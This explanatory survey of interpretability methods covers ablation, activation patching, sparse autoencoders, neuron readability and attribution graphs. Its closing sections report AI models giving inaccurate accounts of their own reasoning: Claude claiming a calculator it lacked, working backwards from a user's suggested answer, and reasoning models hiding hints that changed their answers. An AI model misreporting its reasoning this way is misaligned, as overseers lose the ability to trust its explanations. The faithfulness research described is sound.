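Researchers can also look for important parts of a model by removing them, but later layers may change their output in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model as it recalled facts. They first calculated how much each layer's output contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer, replacing its output with what it had produced for other prompts, and measured how far the score fell.

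For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop would be expected to be at least as large as that contribution, since later layers also lose whatever they had been using from the ablated layer. In one example, ablating the attention layer at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it by less.

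In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 points to the score would then lower it by only about 0.6 points. The model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, so McGrath and colleagues ruled out the explanation that such training had taught it to cope with missing parts. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant in the intact model. The same problem arises wherever a behaviour has several sufficient causes.

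### Switching on a dormant pathway

An intervention can also make an unimportant part seem important. The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction in a layer, which they often do because models seem to represent many properties as directions. If h and h′ are a layer's activations in two runs, and v is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces h with

h + [(h′ − h)·v]v

The patch copies the component along the direction v from the other run and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction for which the patch changes the output as intended.

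*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates what can go wrong, using a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal to the output. The table shows the result when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with the input 5.

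| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching the third unit, although patching either of the first two units alone does nothing. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads this difference over both units. This switches on the second unit, which the network never otherwise uses.

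Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences with two names, like those above. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the model handles such sentences with attention heads and that the MLP layers contribute little. Makelov and colleagues designed their patches to make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a 100% fall in the model's preference for the correct name means that it favors neither name on average.

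| What they patched at layer 8 | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so the activations can vary along most dimensions without affecting the output. The trained direction's effect depended heavily on its component in these dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream still worked when they removed the component that does not affect the name-copying heads.

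"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" (Makelov et al., 2023) links activation patching to fact editing. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as patching the MLP's activations along one direction, and the patch fails without the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. An edit can therefore open a new pathway through a layer that did not hold the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact does not reliably show which layer is best to edit. This is not a flaw in editing methods, since they are meant to change the model.

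### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that a good direction can also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

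Their example is the third unit of the copying network, with direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the test result depends on the length of this vector. Without rescaling, patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction seems to fail. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to make the failure worse. Rescaling gives (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along that direction produces an output of exactly 5. The mixed direction also passes after rescaling, because both directions leave the same remainder in this network. The network therefore cannot be used to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

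Wu and colleagues objected more strongly to the experiments. For the factual prompts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for others. In the experiment with names, patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regarded as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a preference can halve without any real change in behaviour, as when an answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

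That last point is weaker here. GPT-2 Small initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces this to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also tested the direction on names and sentence patterns that they had not used in training. The objections do not explain why patching the whole MLP had no such effect, or why random weights worked as well. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part does not by itself discredit a direction, and that the patch really does affect the network. But the effect shows what the network can be made to do, which does not establish that the MLP normally carries information about the names.

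Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check, comparing the effect of patching a trained direction with the effect of patching the whole layer at the same place. They proved that if a layer's activations are split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole layer. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one trained direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire review did.

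Much of this excess came from how DAS chooses directions, usually by rewarding larger effects without limit. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess just before the output by instead training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Inside the networks, directions trained in the usual way had effects even at places where patching everything had no significant effect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than patching everything, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%. An excess therefore does not prove that a direction is wrong or make it a better explanation.

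## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into readable features

Probes and trained patching directions can only find a property that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a layer's activations into thousands or millions of learned features without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature means. Anthropic used the method in 2024 to find millions of features in one of its commercial models. Since then, several groups have found that the usual tests of such features give similar results when part of the set-up is random.

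### Neurons with unrelated jobs

Many neurons, the hidden units of a network, seem to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to unrelated inputs. In the image network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) uses this example to argue that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand.

*what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction to the subject, describes how researchers tested whether a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting something less obvious that they share, such as sleekness. They generated many images that strongly activated the neuron. If it detected sleekness, some of the images should have contained snakes or ferrets, but the neuron responded only to cats and cars.

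Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

The superposition hypothesis became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

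### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two activations and must store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Its activations are then the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products and applies ReLU.

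| Active features | Stored activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, because its overlap with the other two is negative and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two features active at once are recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 1% of the cases where at least one is.

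Neither activation has a simple meaning by itself. The second, for instance, is positive for B and negative for C. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so a layer could hold many more features than dimensions with much less interference than in this example.

### From activations to features

If superposition is right, the way to read a layer is to find the overlapping directions. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose on activations recorded from the model. It turns the activations, x, into a much longer list, z, and then rebuilds x from it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations:

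z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry zⱼ is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column dⱼ of W_dec is that feature's direction. If x has 2,304 entries, z might have 73,728. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in z so that most of its entries are zero for any given token. Some newer designs, such as TopK, instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

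The loss does not measure meaning, so the method assumes that the sparsest way to rebuild the activations uses the same features as the model. This assumption can fail even in the example above. If A and B usually occur together, a single learned feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds the pair with an activation of 1, whereas separate features require activations totaling 2. The merged feature incurs half the penalty, so training may produce it even if the model uses A and B separately. The penalty also shrinks activations. For one feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE gives it an activation of 0.9.

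To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those passages have in common. Researchers can then score the label by how accurately a separate language model uses it to predict where the feature is active in other text.

Steering tests whether the feature affects the model's behaviour. To hold feature j at a chosen value c, researchers replace x with

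x + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

and let the model continue from there. If raising a feature labelled "French" makes the model answer in French, its direction affects the output in the way the label suggests. As with patching, this shows what the direction can make the model do, and the model may not normally use it that way.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

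One feature in the largest SAE responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. According to *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026), a podcast about the study, the altered model stayed fluent but mentioned the Pacific and the bay when someone asked for a cookie recipe.

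The researchers also found features for errors in computer code, flattery and deception. They warned against reading too much into these, since a model may need a feature for deception just to understand a story about a liar. They said their list of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active on a large sample of text. The researchers expected finding all the features with their current methods to take more computing power than training the model had. They also had no objective way to tell whether one SAE was better than another.

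SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the part they leave out matters for the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts when it has to continue from an SAE's reconstruction instead of its own activations. With the best SAEs of the time, its predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda agreed with the point but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

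### Labels from the strongest examples

A feature's label can fit every example the labeler saw and still be wrong. Suppose a feature activates at 10 on 100 passages about chess and at 4 on 9,900 passages about other contests. Someone who reads only the 20 strongest examples would probably label the feature "chess", which covers only 1% of the passages where it is active.

Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They searched several collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT and combinations of neurons. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme in one collection but a different theme in another. Each collection covers only a narrow range of English, so its top sentences may resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues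 recommended testing every proposed meaning on more than one collection.

Learned features have the same weakness when their labels are based on the examples that activate them most strongly. Scoring a label on weaker activations as well would expose the mistake in the chess example. But even a label that correctly predicts where a feature is active may not help much in explaining what the model learned.

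### Random weights, seeds and directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and, as a control, on versions of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers in several ways. They then had a language model label the features and score the labels. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

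An SAE can find interpretable features in a random transformer because the model still receives real text, and its activations at each position still depend on the word there. For example, the SAE can find a feature that is active on "cat", and "cat" is an accurate label for it, although the model has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues recommended routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract each feature is.

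The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one SAE. SAEs with the ReLU design above were more stable than TopK ones. If two equally good SAEs divide the same activations differently, we can't say that either has found the model's own list of features, and the literature describes such features as not identifiable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

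Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they knew. The data contained 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and they trained four kinds of SAE on it, each with 3,200 features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none, and one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, yet they reconstructed about 67% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features that don't match the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

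The researchers then trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and compared them with SAEs that had some weights fixed or restricted. One version had fixed, random feature directions. In another, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third had fixed, random encoder weights, which largely determine what text activates each feature.

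| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that high scores on these four measures are not enough to show that an SAE's features are meaningful. The experiment does not show that the features of fully trained SAEs are meaningless, because the SAEs they were compared with were only partly random. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Even when the directions are fixed, training can still determine what text activates them.

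### Comparisons with simple probes

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with a task people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 data sets that required sorting text into two classes. They concentrated on difficult conditions where readable features might help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes that used SAE features sometimes did best on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods to choose from did not consistently improve results.

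Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. A linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Probes on SAE features fit the training examples but did clearly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

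Comparisons between probes and SAEs unfairly favour probes if the aim is discovery, because someone has already named the concept and labelled examples of it. An SAE can be trained without either, so a researcher who does not know what is wrong with a model can look at which features are active when it misbehaves, and may notice something that nobody would have trained a probe to find.

### Use in audits

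Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate worrying model behavior. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important active features, such as those for distress or for the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts, or as parts of a circuit. Anthropic used SAEs this way in its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, comparing contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant features.

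The main practical difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. If 50 features are active at a time, an ordinary SAE gives 15,000 activations for a 300-token reply, while a turn-averaged one gives 50.

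They compared an ordinary SAE with a turn-averaged SAE on a middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged a larger set of turns. When asked to pick out one turn from ten using only its features, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often identify exact phrases. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn in 77% of cases. These results suggest that averaging gives better summaries. They do not test whether the model being explained uses the features, because the judge only compared the descriptions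 with the text.

### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the original case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

The essay re-examines the early evidence from Inception v1. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. Another well-known example was a car feature that seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata found that no later layer retrieves it.

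Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but changed its design in ways that help deep layers learn, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. The essay also describes versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, rather than more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons.

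For language models, Cammarata proposes that many apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from GPT-2, because "one main job" is a looser standard than capturing half of the variation in activation. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

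Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If neurons affect the model's output mainly through their strong activations, a label based on a neuron's strongest examples may still describe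 most of what the neuron does for the model, even if it doesn't fit the weaker activations. However, a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability, as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how well another model could use them. Given a description, the model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, its activations would be harder to predict on passages about Utah. In a stricter test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair.

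The result about weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron were readable, an explanation of a single token would be enormous. The post also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a block that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched.

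Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a conclusion closer to Cammarata's by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

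In practical tests, neurons have performed similarly to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models, all without training an SAE. Earlier, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had also found little difference in readability between neurons and SAE features.

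Even if MLP neurons were readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that it probably occurs in the residual stream, where there is much more need to compress information, but that interference would cause too much noise if it also occurred in the MLP neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons to read instead.

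## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to link a model's learned features into a diagram of the steps behind a single output, which a list of features alone does not show. They tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model at the time. In one example, the model correctly added 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the usual school method, which did not match the steps they had traced.

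### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the diagram an attribution graph. To build one, they first need a version of the model made of readable parts. A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer n is

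ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and Wₖₙ holds the weights from those features to layer n. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises feature activity as well as errors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Swapping every MLP for these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers.

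The predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features predict 8, the error term is 2. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position attends to the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. If the MLP outputs 6 on a different input and the features predict 5, the fixed error term brings the total to 7 instead of 6.

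With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times the weight between the two. A feature's input is the sum of these effects and any contributions from error terms. If a feature receives 3 and 1.5 from two other features and 0.5 from an error term, its input is 5, and the other features account for 90% of it. Nobody can trace the remaining 0.5 further back, because error terms have no links leading into them.

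Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a pruning algorithm removes the features and links that have little influence on the output, whether directly or through other features. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play similar roles.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to intervene on that model. The researchers usually reverse the sign of a group's activations and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

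### Rough size and last digit

Two-digit addition is an unusually good test for this method because there are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran them all and recorded when each feature was active, which led them to correct several of their labels. One feature detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, although they had thought, from examples of ordinary text, that it detected any sum ending in 5.

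For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main kinds of path, which ran side by side:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the two numbers | One is near 30, the other near 59 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither description alone gives the answer, but a sum that is within 5 of 92 and ends in 5 must be 95. The graph also had a path of intermediate precision, which helped narrow down the sum's size.

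The features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. The model needs something like them because a single feature cannot detect directly from two numbers that they add up to 5. A feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together use the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so the feature will also be active for a sum that makes 4 or 6. A single linear layer cannot compute exclusive-or for much the same reason.

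Interventions gave evidence that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

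The model also uses these features outside arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume was published in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

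Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so one might expect Claude to use circles like those Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that larger language models use a similar method, combining circles of several sizes with a record of each number's magnitude. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, but some important features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, do not fit it. Nobody has settled which description is better, and transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

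### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer the sum in one word and then explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before.

Claude described a method in which the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits. In the graph, the rough size of the sum comes directly from the two numbers, and it mostly survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features. Claude correctly described combining 6 with 9, but it left out the estimate of size and added a carrying step that does not appear in the graph. The graph is incomplete, so the model could still carry in the parts it misses, and the evidence that the model uses the two paths is stronger than the evidence that it never carries.

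Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Its ability to do sums came from training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Neither process requires the explanation to match the calculation. In a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic reported that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. This kind of arithmetic may be part of that automatic processing.

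### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model without error terms on a smaller research model with 18 layers. The replacement model produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text is probably higher. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' predictions of the MLP outputs had an average normalised error of 21.7%. When Claude refused a garbled request for malware, almost everything in the graph at the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

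The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and described them as a biased sample. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs also show what information attention moves between positions, but not why the model attends to those positions. For example, when "Aunt" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Aunt Sally", induction heads (described in the first section) help the model to write "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made this more likely, but not how the model found it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option. In July 2025, Anthropic published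 a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs.

Interventions are a weaker check than they may seem, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Some of the agreement between the graph's predictions and the intervention results is also guaranteed, because the procedure holds part of the network fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. In broader tests on individual pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of an ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

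Other groups have since rebuilt the method for models with downloadable weights. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, lists open software libraries that support models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

The most specific criticism is that a cross-layer transcoder can make a calculation appear to have fewer steps than it does. Suppose a model uses fact A to work out B at one layer, then uses B to work out C at a later one. A transcoder feature for A can write to both layers, so it can supply C directly. The training penalty favours this shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of two, but the model itself works out C from B. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose workings are known. It also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders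 sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar when a model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the model seemed to pass through seven steps of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, all of these became features in the first layer. They consider the shorter graph easier to read but acknowledge that it can hide steps the model takes. So the number of steps in a graph is not good evidence of how many the model used. For addition, the argument about sums that make 5 gives a separate reason to think that at least one intermediate step is real.

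### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained how it did the sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first, then computes the answer from text that includes that reasoning. Developers train many current models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

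Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut short or reworded Claude models' chains of thought, or inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the part that changed. They found that how much the same model depended on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

An answer can also depend on misleading reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. In another case, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 as part of a longer calculation. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

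In the third case, the user gave the same cosine problem, in which the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and said they had already worked out the final answer as 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had obtained this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) Deleting or altering the 0.8 might well change the final answer, so someone who tried this could conclude that the reasoning was genuine. To check their account, the researchers varied the suggested answer. The cosine reasoning always led to the suggested number, while the model always found the correct square root.

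These examples show that the method can sometimes distinguish honest working from working backwards. But the researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they have not shown that the method works on ordinary conversations. The graph also does not explain attention patterns, so it could not show why Claude attended to the suggested answer.

### Planting hints in questions

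A simpler experiment, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, did not require access to the model's activations. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the cues.

Chen and colleagues applied this approach to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so greater length did not indicate faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly at first, but the gains levelled off.

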